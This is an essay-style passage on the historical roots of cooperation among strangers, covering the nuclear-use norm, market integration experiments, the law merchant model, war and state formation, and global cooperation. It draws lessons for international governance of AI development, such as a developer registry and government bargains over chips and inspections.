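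These figures may overstate what people would accept, because survey respondents have not heard the arguments that a real crisis would provoke. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that public outrage alone has held leaders back. If a norm has mattered, it has done so mainly among the few politicians, officers and advisers who would take part in the decision. Such a norm can work without being popular, but a change of leadership can weaken it quickly.

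The nature of the weapon has also helped sustain the norm. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a complete ban on a type of weapon is easier to keep than a partial one, because a partial ban leaves the parties to argue over how much is allowed and where. The norm rules out any use of nuclear weapons in war, and the whole world would soon know if a state broke it. But because the norm covers only use, it did not stop the nuclear powers from building some 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

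### A line for AI

A similar norm for AI would first need a clear line. "Develop AI safely" is not one, because every company can claim to be doing so. A ceiling on the compute used to train a model is more definite, but any particular number is arbitrary, and better methods let developers do more with the same chips. The parties would have to keep revising the number, and each time they could argue again about where to set it. Rules about how AI is used can be simpler. For example, a rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon is easy to understand. However, the nuclear precedent suggests that a norm about use may do little to slow the development of more capable systems, which people who fear losing control of AI consider dangerous in itself.

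As with the penalties discussed earlier, breaches of a norm would also have to be visible. A rival could not easily see, for example, whether a government had handed a launch decision to software. Internalised norms would be most valuable where breaches are hard to see, because they influence people whom no outsider can watch. An engineer who regards safety testing as a duty will do it without an inspector present, and may speak up if the company stops testing. But a company can weaken that safeguard by hiring and promoting people who don't share this sense of duty.

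Finally, the decision-makers on each side would have to share the norm and believe that those on the other side shared it too. There are few enough of them to make this possible, and voluntary pledges show that many are willing to endorse caution in words. But they also answer to colleagues and compatriots who may admire speed and regard restraint as disloyal. Such approval and contempt can sustain a norm of winning the race just as they can sustain a norm of caution. Supporters of the nuclear norm had decades to persuade others and could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas supporters of an AI norm would have to succeed sooner and before any comparable disaster.

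## Does trade make strangers trustworthy?

People may have learned to treat strangers fairly through trade, without a common faith or a watchful god. A family that lives on what it grows or hunts deals mostly with relatives and neighbours, while one that buys its food has to deal with people it barely knows. Buyers and sellers both miss out on trades if neither expects honest treatment. Market integration is the degree to which people buy what they need from strangers. According to the market integration hypothesis, people who frequently trade learn norms for such dealings. Hruschka and Henrich suggest that they may eventually internalise these norms, and so treat strangers fairly even when they have nothing to sell. Montesquieu similarly wrote in 1748 that commerce softens barbaric ways, but Marx expected markets to set people against one another.

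### Fairness in fifteen societies

In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues published the main test of the hypothesis. They worked in 15 societies, including Hadza foragers and a small town in Missouri, and measured market integration by the share of calories people bought. In the first of three games, a player divided about a day's wage with an anonymous member of the same community. In the second, the other player could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The third game added an onlooker. If the sum was 100, the onlooker received 50 and could spend 10 of it to take 30 from a player who had made a low offer.

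Where the share of food bought was 20 percentage points higher, players offered 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the sum, depending on the game. On this estimate, people who buy all their food would offer 10 to 17 points more than people who buy none. Followers of a world religion also tended to offer more, though not in every game.

A separate result was that people in larger communities were more willing to reject a low offer or pay to punish one. This fits the earlier evidence that reputation weakens as groups grow, which makes penalties more important.

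A comparison of fifteen societies cannot show whether markets make people fair. People who already deal easily with strangers may adopt markets sooner, and places with markets usually also have more roads, schools and police, which might themselves affect how fairly people behave.

### Did the markets come first?

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, used folklore to compare many more societies. He counted ideas related to trade and money in the tales of 943 pre-industrial groups, along with ideas such as trust, fairness and guilt. Groups whose tales mentioned trade more also mentioned trust more, even when he compared only neighbours less than 100 kilometres apart, though the overall correlation was modest, at 0.25. He counted mentions without regard to context, so a tale about a merchant who swindles a trusting buyer would add to both totals. Enke found a similar pattern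 when he used only differences in trade that came from old trade routes or varied local ecology, but he describes this causal evidence as tentative.

*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) compared 543 people within 13 villages in Greenland, so differences between villages could not explain the results. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) describes the game, which used private die rolls, as did the study from north-western China. In some versions, a player who reported a high number earned more at somebody else's expense. Villagers who took part in the market economy were more honest toward anonymous others and treated insiders and outsiders alike. Those who did not were more honest when a lie would hurt a fellow villager. Kinship, religion and childhood background did not account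 for the difference. But nobody assigned the villagers to their occupations, so people with different values may have chosen different work.

Evidence from Ethiopia comes closer to an experiment. Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, studied the Arsi Oromo, whose markets grew out of military camps that Emperor Menelik set up after conquering them in the late nineteenth century. Menelik chose sites that were easy to defend, so a settlement's distance from a market has little to do with how its people once felt about trade. Rustagi compared members of the same clan who used the same market but lived at different distances from it. In a two-player public goods game, each participant stated how much they would contribute for each amount the other player might give. The correlation between the two amounts would be 1 for someone who gave more whenever the other player did,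 and 0 for a complete free rider. This correlation fell by 0.18 for each additional 1.1 hours' walk to the market. People who lived that much farther away also spent six fewer hours a month guarding their shared forest.

People at these markets trade mainly livestock, and a buyer can't easily tell whether an animal is healthy. Rustagi found no such effect near markets for goods such as aluminium utensils and polyester cloth, which a buyer can check on the spot. People who lived near those markets were also better off than people farther away, so prosperity alone does not explain the result. Trade seems to have encouraged honesty mainly where sales depended on it. The herders could also punish cheats. Oromo people announce their clan when they greet one another, so cheated buyers can refuse to deal with the seller's whole clan.

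People who choose to trade may already be more trusting, a problem that a randomised trial avoids. In *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust*, Jha, Shayo and Weiss randomly assigned some of 1,345 Israelis to receive stocks worth about $50 or $100, which they could hold or trade for up to seven weeks. Afterwards, 24% of the control group said that most people can be trusted, and those given stocks were 5.9 percentage points more likely to say so. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 11.4 points, and people may not behave as their survey answers suggest.

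Studies of the Hadza, who until recently had little contact with markets, give mixed results. In *Do religious and market-based institutions promote cooperation in Hadza hunter-gatherers?*, Stagnaro, Stibbard-Hawkes and Apicella tested 172 people from 15 camps and found some evidence that those near markets favoured their own group less. In newer work, described in Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, players could give tokens to a campmate or take tokens from them. Players more familiar with market societies were less likely to take tokens when they already had more, but were also more accepting of inequality in general.

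### What kind of fairness is this?

Fairness can hardly have begun with markets. *Markets, Religion, Community Size and the Evolution of Fairness* (2025) points to living hunter-gatherers who share food, hunt together and help raise one another's children in camps where many members are unrelated. Economic games may also fail to measure this kind of generosity. *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking's study of the Tsimane of Bolivia, found that people who gave more in games did not reliably share more food, do more common work or contribute more to a feast. Naar's review of such research, *Gaming Anthropology* (2020), concluded that game results do not reliably carry over to other people or contexts.

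Henrich accepts part of the objection. He thinks the games measure norms for brief dealings over cash, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. The hypothesis is then that markets teach people how to deal with strangers in market-like settings, which is a narrower claim but easier to defend. That could help a large society run smoothly without explaining how it became large. Markets do not appear in the best-supported model from the test of 17 drivers of growth.

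Not every market builds trust between the people who trade in it. A trader's record affects later dealings only if people can connect it with the trader. In *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, Choi and Storr (2020) had players trade in a laboratory market where they could break their agreements, then tested how much they trusted their former partners. Players who could learn about one another while trading trusted partners who had mostly kept their word more than those who had mostly broken it, but past dealings made no difference when the market was more impersonal.

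### The good name of a merchant

Merchants who traded over long distances had to rely on agents they could not supervise. In the eleventh century, a merchant in Cairo might ship cloth to an agent in Sicily, who could sell it and lie about the price. The economic historian Avner Greif studied letters, preserved in a Cairo synagogue, from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa. He argued that these traders hired one another as agents and all refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member of the group.

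Suppose a merchant's agent can steal 100 once, or stay honest and earn 10 more per voyage than he could in other work. If only that merchant dismisses him for stealing, he can keep the 100 and find another employer. If every merchant refuses to hire him, he loses 10 on each later voyage, so theft does not pay if he expects to make more than ten of them.

A merchant might still be tempted to ignore the boycott and hire a known cheat, which would be second-order free riding. Greif argues that the cheat would need higher pay to stay honest, because other merchants already shun him and he has less future income to lose. Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to join the boycott.

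Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They found that Maghribi traders took disputes to Jewish and Muslim courts and worked with outsiders, and they saw little evidence that the whole group boycotted cheats. Greif replied that they had misread the letters and that courts mattered little in relations between merchants and agents. Reputation and courts can also support each other. A court can establish what an agent did, and other merchants can then refuse to hire him in places the court cannot reach. The Maghribi traders are therefore not a safe example of commerce without public courts, although their letters clearly show that they cared a great deal about their reputations.

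### A judge who can only keep records

A boycott works best in a group whose members hear about one another. In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast asked how reputation could work among merchants who might never meet again, as at the medieval fairs in Champagne. They modelled a judge, called the law merchant, who keeps records but cannot seize goods or imprison anyone.

In each round of the model, every trader meets a new partner. If both are honest, each gains 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains α, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A round has five steps:

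1. Each trader pays the judge a fee Q to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. A trader who skips this step cannot bring a complaint later.
2. If both have paid the fee and have clean records, they trade honestly. Otherwise each expects the other to cheat.
3. A trader whose partner cheats can pay C to bring a complaint. The judge establishes what happened and awards the victim J.
4. The cheat decides whether to pay J.
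5. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment, and every later partner who asks will learn of it.

The system is a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep even though no higher authority can compel it. Three conditions make it so. The award must at least cover the price of a complaint, or victims will stay silent. It must also be at least as large as α − 1, the extra gain from cheating. Finally, it must not exceed what the cheat would lose by refusing to pay, which is the value of honest trade in all later rounds. If a trader values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, those later rounds are worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). The conditions are therefore

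J ≥ C and α − 1 ≤ J ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose that cheating earns 2, the fee is 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5 and the award is 1.5. If δ is 0.9, future trade is worth 8.1, so a cheat would rather pay the award than lose that trade. Cheating is then unprofitable, because the award is more than the extra gain of 1 from cheating. If δ is 0.5, future trade is worth only 0.9. A cheat would then refuse to pay any award large enough to deter cheating, and the system fails.

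The arrangement also deals with second-order free riders. Traders consult the records because they would otherwise have no protection, and victims complain because they receive compensation. The judge might take bribes or threaten to falsify a record, but Milgrom and colleagues show that the prospect of losing future fees can prevent this under some conditions.

The model has the same historical weakness as Greif's account. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the counts of Champagne provided courts at the fairs, and these courts had real power over debtors. But the model's reasoning does not depend on the history. It shows that a record can replace personal acquaintance, and to some extent force, if traders value their future business enough.

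### Does trade keep the peace?

The merchants in these accounts wanted to go on trading, but rival states may care more about power. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal studied pairs of states over about a century and found fewer military disputes between those that depended more on trade with each other. When that dependence was one standard deviation higher, the risk of a dispute was roughly two fifths lower. But peace also encourages trade, and researchers disagree about how much of the link remains after accounting for that. Heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent them from going to war in 1914.

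Trade could restrain governments through their voters. Jha and colleagues report that, in earlier work on the Israeli trial, people assigned stocks became more supportive of parties that promoted peace. The stocks came from both Israeli and Palestinian exchanges, so some participants had a small stake in the other side's economy.

Trade with other countries can make two rivals more likely to fight each other. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig explained why in 2008. War interrupts trade between the two sides, which gives both a reason to settle a dispute. Suppose a country gains 10 a year from trade with its rival. If it has no other partners, it would lose all 10 in a war. If trade with other countries could replace 8 of the 10, it would lose only 2 in trade, and its leaders could take a harder line. Data on conflicts from 1950 to 2000 supported both parts of the argument.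 Countries that traded more with each other were less likely to fight, but countries more open to trade with the rest of the world were more likely to.

This finding may not apply fully to the United States and China. A war between them would disrupt trade far beyond their own, so neither could count on replacing what it lost. But the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence favours peace only while leaders expect trade to continue. In 1941 Japan relied on the United States for most of its oil. The American government cut off the supply that summer, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

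### Chips that nobody can make alone

Companies that build advanced AI depend on one of the world's most international supply chains. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML has been able to supply the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean companies make much of the memory, Japanese companies make many of the specialised chemicals, and China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths. A complete break in this trade would hurt every country involved, which should encourage caution.

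The American and Chinese governments have treated this dependence mainly as a danger. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for several rare earths in 2025. Both governments have also spent heavily on making at home what their companies used to buy abroad. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the tactic behind these export restrictions weaponized interdependence, in which a state that controls a central point in a network uses it to put pressure on others.

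Efforts to become self-sufficient protect a country from such pressure, but they also reduce what it would lose in a conflict. Taiwan is the clearest example. Some analysts believe TSMC's factories help protect the island, because China needs their chips and an invasion would probably shut them down. The fewer advanced chips China can buy from TSMC, the less the factories protect Taiwan. If Copeland is right, a government that expects to lose access anyway may also see an advantage in acting early. The chip trade probably still restrains both sides, but it has not made them trust each other, and the restraint is likely to weaken as each finds substitutes.

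### A ledger for developers

The goodwill that trade seems to create is unlikely to restrain rival AI developers. Arsi herders in Ethiopia had reason to be honest because they wanted to sell animals to buyers who could not judge the animals' quality. American and Chinese developers seldom need each other as customers, and each can gain if the other falls behind. The Arsi had also lived with their markets for about a century, far longer than AI developers are likely to have.

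The law merchant's records are a more promising model because they do not require goodwill. A registry could list what each AI developer has promised, any breaches that inspectors have confirmed and whether the developer has corrected them. Chip suppliers, cloud companies, insurers and governments could consult it before signing a contract. The registry would not need the power to enforce those promises itself, just as World Trade Organization panels can rule against a state but cannot force it to comply. Because there are so few frontier developers, the records would also take little work to keep and consult.

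The registry would still depend on inspectors for reliable facts. If they couldn't examine data centres and models, it would mostly collect accusations and denials.

Developers would also need something to lose. If a Chinese company cannot buy American chips however well it behaves, a clean record is worth nothing to it in that market. It is much like a trader with an unpaid judgment, who has no reason to be honest because nobody will deal honestly with him. A registry could work across the two blocs only if good conduct earned access to something valuable on the other side.

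Like other threats based on reputation, a registry would also fail to deter a developer that expected a lasting advantage from a single breach. Such a developer is in the same position as the trader whose δ is 0.5. A registry therefore works best for commitments such as testing models before release and reporting accidents, among developers that share suppliers and customers.

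## How much of the growth came from war and coercion?

The statistical model that best accounts for the growth of past polities includes military technology but not markets or punishing gods. This fits an old idea that large societies grew because strong groups conquered weak ones and made them pay tribute. If conquest explains most of the growth, history has little to offer governments that must manage AI without fighting each other. But war can also enlarge societies in other ways. A threatened ruler may have to bargain with his own subjects for money and soldiers, and groups whose members cooperate well may outlast groups whose members do not.

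### Losers with nowhere to go

Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, rejected the idea that villages formed states by agreement. He claimed that no independent political unit, from village to empire, had ever given up its sovereignty without outside pressure. But people fought in many places where no state arose, so he looked for a condition that would explain why war led to states only in some places.

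Carneiro compared the Amazon basin with the coast of Peru to find the condition under which war produces states. Amazonian villages usually lay at least 10 or 15 miles apart, with unclaimed forest between them. They fought often, for revenge, women or prestige, but the losers could move away and farm just as well elsewhere. Farmers on the Peruvian coast lived in 78 short valleys shut in by mountains, sea and desert, a condition Carneiro called circumscription. Once they had filled the good land, they fought over it, and a defeated village could stay only if it submitted and paid tribute. Villages became chiefdoms, the strongest chiefdom took over the valley, and the strongest valleys conquered their neighbours.

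How much a victor can take from a village depends on how well the villagers could live elsewhere. Suppose they harvest 100 units of food and could harvest 95 on free land. If the victor demands more than 5, they will leave. If the free land would yield only 20, he can take almost 80.

Carneiro added that dense neighbouring populations or unusually rich land can keep people from moving away as effectively as mountains. On the fertile floodplain of the Amazon, some chiefs ruled many communities, although hundreds of miles of forest lay behind it.

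Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, objected that Carneiro took the wish to conquer for granted. They compared the aims of war in 166 societies.

| Levels of government above the community | Societies | Fought to subjugate people or territory | Fought for land | Fought for plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| 1 | 43 | 12% | 44% | 72% |
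| 2 | 22 | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 18 | 61% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 11 | 82% | 27% | 27% |

Zinkina and colleagues conclude that conquest is more a result of chiefdoms and states than a cause of them. They also point to the New Guinea highlands, where crowded farmers fought for thousands of years without forming chiefdoms. The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a village that conquers its neighbours no longer counts as an independent village and moves to a lower row. Still, clearly not every crowded community tried conquest.

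In later work Carneiro proposed a different first step, in which allied villages chose a war leader who gained a little more power in each war and eventually refused to give it up. Zinkina and colleagues find this plausible but think it would work just as well without mountains or deserts. *Early State Formation* rejects circumscription altogether and argues that early states arose only where wild food was unusually abundant.

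### Rulers who needed money

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war shaped the states of Europe. The continent had about 500 largely independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. As armies grew and fortresses became more expensive, rulers needed more money than their own estates could supply, so they taxed their subjects and set up offices to assess and collect the taxes. These offices remained after the war and made it easier to pay for the next one. Rulers who could not raise enough money lost territory to those who could. Poland's nobles, for example, kept their king short of money and soldiers, and three neighbouring powers divided up the country between 1772 and 1795.

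Taxing by force alone was slow and expensive, because people hid their wealth or rebelled, and merchants could take their money elsewhere. Many rulers therefore bargained with the people they taxed. After 1688 the English crown depended on Parliament to pay for its wars against France, and Parliament has met every year since 1689. Russia's rulers had fewer rich cities to tax or borrow from and relied more on force, binding peasants to the land and nobles to state service.

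War does not always build states. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that the wars of nineteenth-century Latin America mostly left governments in debt, because they paid for the fighting with foreign loans and customs duties instead of taxing their own people. War seems to build a state only if the rulers have to raise the resources for it at home and are able to.

### Groups that outlast other groups

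Tilly's rulers knew they wanted revenue, even though they didn't intend to build modern states. Cultural group selection can work without anyone understanding which institutions help. A norm spreads because the groups that have it win wars, attract migrants or are copied by other groups. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and others who developed the theory argue that this can happen if people learn norms from their own group, groups differ in their norms, and those differences affect which groups succeed.

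Researchers measure the second condition with a statistic called F, the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups. For two equally large groups,

F = [½(p₁ − p)² + ½(p₂ − p)²] / [p(1 − p)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that hold a norm, and p is their average. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other hold it, F is 0.16. In a simple model, competition between groups can favour a norm that costs its follower c and gives the group b if F exceeds c/b, the same form as the rules for kin and reputation. With F at 0.16, the benefit has to be a little over six times the cost. Genes differ far less between neighbouring groups. In a study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the highest genetic F was 0.002, which would require a benefit 500 times the cost. Culture therefore gives group competition much more to work on than genes do.

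Conquest and extinction spread norms slowly. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995, from records of how often groups in New Guinea died out, that a useful norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups in a region this way. Copying is faster and doesn't require killing anyone. For example, German dye companies built the first industrial research laboratories and dominated the world market by 1900, and British and American companies later copied them.

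If competition between culturally different groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should cooperate more readily with groups whose norms resemble their own. Handley and Mathew (2020) tested this prediction in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. They asked 759 herders from nine clans in four Kenyan ethnic groups whether they agreed with each of 49 norms. The herders also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group.

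F, a measure of cultural difference between groups, ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between sections of the same ethnic group and from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups. A rise in F from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability that a herder would approve of cooperating. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect, as one might expect if much of the selection happened through war.

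The result fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Cultural difference and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study also gave nearly everyone who judged stories about another ethnic group the same score for cultural difference, an average over all pairs of groups. It therefore mainly compares fellow members of an ethnic group with outsiders. The Rendille were an exception because some of them judged stories about the Samburu in particular. The Rendille approved more of cooperating with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although the other clan was culturally closer. Need seems to have mattered more than similarity in this case, because the Rendille are few and militarily weak and need the Samburu as friends.

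Another objection is that norms spread because they suit individuals, or the powerful, rather than the group. Handley and Mathew reply that herders would also gain from peace with their neighbours. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men, and elders try to negotiate treaties, yet the norms still favour raids on other ethnic groups. But raiding can benefit those who survive it. Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham found that among the Nyangatom, who live near the Turkana, men who had often raided when young had more wives and children later in life.

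The mathematics is also less general than it looks. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, show that outside the simplest models of cooperation, cultural distance between groups can either help or hinder norms that benefit the group. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* classes cultural group selection as an explanatory framework, not a mechanism. That seems right, because the theory covers conquest, migration and imitation, so almost any spread of a useful norm can count as evidence for it. The interesting question is which of the three spread the norm.

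### Seventeen possible drivers

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared the main theories on the same data, Seshat's records of 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE, in steps of a century. The three outcomes to predict were a polity's size, its levels of hierarchy, and how specialised its government was, judged by features such as full-time judges and a formal legal code. The study tested every combination of 17 possible predictors, more than 100,000 in all, and penalised each extra term so that complicated models had no built-in advantage.

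To infer causes, they relied on the order of events, as in the study of moralising religion described earlier. If cavalry reaches a region and its polities are larger a century later, they may simply have been growing already. A predictor therefore counts as a likely cause only if it still improves the prediction after the model has allowed for each polity's own past. For size, the best model was

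S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16M + chance

where S is size now and S′ is size a century later, A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, and L is the number of years since farming became common. M is 0 for a society with neither iron weapons nor cavalry, 1 for one of them and 2 for both. Each whole unit of S stands for a tenfold difference in size. Iron and cavalry together add 0.32, which makes a polity about twice as large after a century as it would otherwise have been. An extra tonne per hectare adds 0.10, or about a quarter. The negative term in S² makes growth level off until one of the drivers changes.

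| Possible driver | Size | Hierarchy | Specialised government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron weapons and cavalry | Very strong support | Very strong support | Very strong support |
| Variety of military technology | Not significant | Supported | Supported |
| Farm yields | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Time since farming began | Strong support | Strong support | Not significant |
| Public works, irrigation, markets, money | No support | No support | No support |
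| Belief in punishing gods | No support | No support | No support |

The largest empires follow the pattern in the equation. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of about 3 million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry arrived, and the maximum size then stayed near that level for almost two thousand years. Farming alone was not enough to produce large states. Of the 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, 23% still had no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres by 1500 CE.

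Models that combined farming with public works, trade and similar services fitted far worse than models that combined it with war. But Turchin and colleagues think such services probably help to maintain large societies even if they did not make them grow. None of the 17 predictors measures reputation or everyday norms, so the test cannot rule those out.

### What do the weapons stand for?

Turchin and colleagues first tried to measure war directly, using 17 indicators of the harm it did, but the historical record had too many gaps. They measured military technology instead, using 46 yes-or-no questions about weapons, armour, fortifications and transport animals. People tend to build expensive defences when their neighbours threaten them, and in the societies with good records, the technology count correlated at more than 0.9 with the harm done by war. It isn't known whether the same is true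 of the poorly recorded societies.

Large states might also have produced better weapons, which would reverse cause and effect. *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier study of the same data, found that the size of a polity and the quality of its government played no major role in the development of its weapons. World population, links between regions, and the arrival of iron and horse riding mattered more.

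That answers the worry about reversed causes, but not the worry about whether weapons are a good measure of war. Horses carry messengers and tax collectors as well as soldiers, and iron makes better farm tools as well as better swords. A ruler can also turn better weapons on his own subjects. Any of these could enlarge a state without more war between states. People invented mounted warfare only once, on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas, and it spread so closely with iron that Turchin and colleagues could not separate their effects. Something else that spread along the same routes may explain part of the growth, and the researchers call their causal conclusions provisional.

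Even where weapons clearly mattered, they may not have made people more cooperative. Several chiefdoms ruled the Hawaiian islands until Western arms arrived in the late eighteenth century and one chief, Kamehameha, used them to unite the islands. Turchin and colleagues favour the theory that competition eliminates badly organised societies, but Hawaii fits a simpler explanation in which one side gains a decisive advantage and takes over the rest.

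In *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), Turchin builds these results into a general theory. As the Complexity Science Hub summarises it, competition between societies produced oppression and inequality, but also institutions that increased welfare. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, reports that a single measure of complexity captures 79% of the variation among the book's 536 polities, close to the 77% found earlier. Scheidel, a historian sympathetic to such work, thinks the theory struggles to explain the Inca, who built a vast empire with llamas but no horses or iron. The book also leaves out causes that operate over shorter periods, as Turchin acknowledges.

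Military competition probably drove much of the growth of the largest states, especially after 1000 BCE, but nobody can say how much. Independent confirmation is still scarce, because six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed used the same database, Seshat.

### Grain, canals and consent

A conqueror gains little from subjects he cannot tax. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states depended on cereals because wheat, barley and rice ripen above ground at a predictable time. An official can see the crop, measure it and carry it to a granary. Cassava, by contrast, can stay in the ground for a year or more, and a tax collector would have to dig it up.

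Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested a similar argument in 2022. They found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, while more productive land alone did not. This challenges the common view that farming created states by producing a surplus. Turchin and colleagues found no such effect of grain, but they studied growth over thousands of years and recorded only whether a society's main crop was a cereal or a root. Grain might help rulers establish themselves and then make little difference to how far their states expand.

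Taxes can also pay for something people want. In 2023 Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring studied places in southern Iraq where rivers had changed course. Farmers left without a river needed canals, which no household could build alone. Governments formed in these places, people built canals and communities began to pay tribute. If governments had begun as a way to rob farmers, a place that had just lost its water should have been less attractive to rulers. Carneiro had dismissed irrigation as a cause because the first states were older than the great canal systems. The Iraqi evidence concerns local governments and smaller canals, so both findings may be correct.

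In 2008, Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher compared 30 premodern states. They found that rulers who depended on taxes from ordinary people tended to provide more public services and accept more limits on their power. Rulers who lived off royal estates, plunder or control of trade routes tended to do less of both. This is only a correlation, and good government may also make people more willing to pay taxes. But the pattern matches Tilly's account of Europe, and the study covers a much wider range of societies.

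Archaeologists have found other signs of consent. ProSocial World's *Cooperation and Collective Action in Deep Time and the Archaeological Record* (2026) reports that early cities in Mexico and Central America with more shared local infrastructure tended to grow larger and last longer. Classical Athens and the Muscogee of south-eastern North America both built round meeting places where councillors could see one another. Open plazas and council houses show that a large society could be run without a palace at its centre, but they do not prove that people obeyed willingly. ProSocial World warns that elites could take over communal symbols and projects for their own benefit.

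Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, tries to reconcile force with consent. He argues that farming conditions and ecology made people more cooperative in some places than in others. Where cooperative habits already existed, war and taxation turned them into lasting institutions. Elsewhere, conflict tended to deepen divisions. The argument could explain why similar wars strengthened some societies and broke others. But it needs evidence that those habits existed before the wars, since otherwise any successful state could too easily be credited with a cooperative past.

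### Bargaining without conquest

Conquest is not an acceptable way to bring the builders of AI under common rules. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a war between them could be as disastrous as the accidents the rules are meant to prevent. It is also dangerous for one side to seek such an advantage that the others cannot resist, as Kamehameha did. This may look less destructive than war, but a government that expects its rival to try it has a strong reason to race, or to attack before the rival succeeds.

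Rivalry might still improve cooperation within each country. Fear of China could persuade American companies to share information about threats or accept government inspectors, much as war made some European taxpayers accept officials, but it would also make an agreement with China harder. *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition* (2020), a news release on the Kenyan study, includes a warning that people's evolved willingness to cooperate may be too limited for global problems. A worldwide agreement would also have no outside rival to hold it together.

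Tilly's bargains are more useful because they can work without a war. A ruler bargained when he needed something that people could withhold. Governments now need AI companies' models and engineers, and the companies need electricity, building permits and protection from foreign spies. A government could offer this help in return for safety tests and access to data centres. It could check some promises by counting chips, which may be as convenient for inspectors as grain was for tax collectors. Rival governments also need things from each other, such as chipmaking equipment and rare earths, though each is trying to become less dependent on the others.

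Such a bargain protects only those who have something to withhold. The Parliament that financed England's wars represented landowners and merchants far better than the labourers who paid taxes on beer and salt. A deal between a government and a few AI companies could likewise serve both parties and leave the public unprotected, and the public would have even less bargaining power if AI reduced the need for workers and soldiers. Like the war leaders Carneiro describes, a government that gains emergency powers over AI may keep them after the emergency, so those who grant the powers should set an end date while the government still needs their consent.

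## Can cooperation become global with no rival group outside it?

Competition with other groups helped spread many of the institutions that let strangers cooperate, and fear of outsiders helped hold societies together. Humanity as a whole has no outsiders. If large-scale cooperation always needs a rival group, it will not become global, and a global agreement on AI would need some other basis.

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) develop this argument most fully in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. They write about the environment, but their reasoning applies to any danger that one society can impose on all the others, and they mention nuclear weapons as an example.

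### Only one planet

Their argument has four premises:

1. Over the long run, human institutions improve mainly through competition between groups, so the process needs many groups.
2. Looking after a whole planet takes institutions that operate at that scale, including ways to enforce cooperation between states.
3. Societies develop rules for managing a resource only after they have grown to the scale at which they exploit it.
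4. Groups that compete on a shared planet gain more from taking its resources than from protecting them for everyone.

Competition could therefore improve global institutions only if there were many global societies, each with its own planet. Some would ruin their planets, and the rules of the survivors would spread. This selection can't happen on a single planet because there would be only one global society.

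The third premise describes a lag between what societies can do and the rules that limit it. Whaling ships let societies take more from the sea, and limits on whaling came only after whales had become scarce. Fines for pollution are still more common within nations than between them. Rules for AI lag in a similar way, since models cross borders easily while the laws that bind their developers are mostly national.

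Competition between states is also slow. Waring and colleagues count about 200 nations that typically last about 250 years, so fewer than one disappears in an average year. They estimate that there are 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. They expect competition among companies to favour those that gain resources, whatever the harm to others. Markets may therefore reward hasty AI developers long before competition between states rewards good regulation.

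Waring and colleagues call their theory new and untested. They concede that existing models of cultural evolution leave out foresight, and that some global rules already exist, including the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on climate change. They also concede that stopping climate change would take far less cooperation than merging humanity into one society. Given these concessions, their claim is that competition between groups will hinder global institutions, though people may still manage to build them on purpose.

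Even in this form, the argument is too strict in requiring many planets, because negotiators can compare treaties on fisheries, ozone and weapons, copy the designs that worked and drop the rest. Thousands of towns and states had also tried inspectors, courts and graduated penalties before anyone proposed them for the world. But nobody can test in advance how these parts would work together at global scale.

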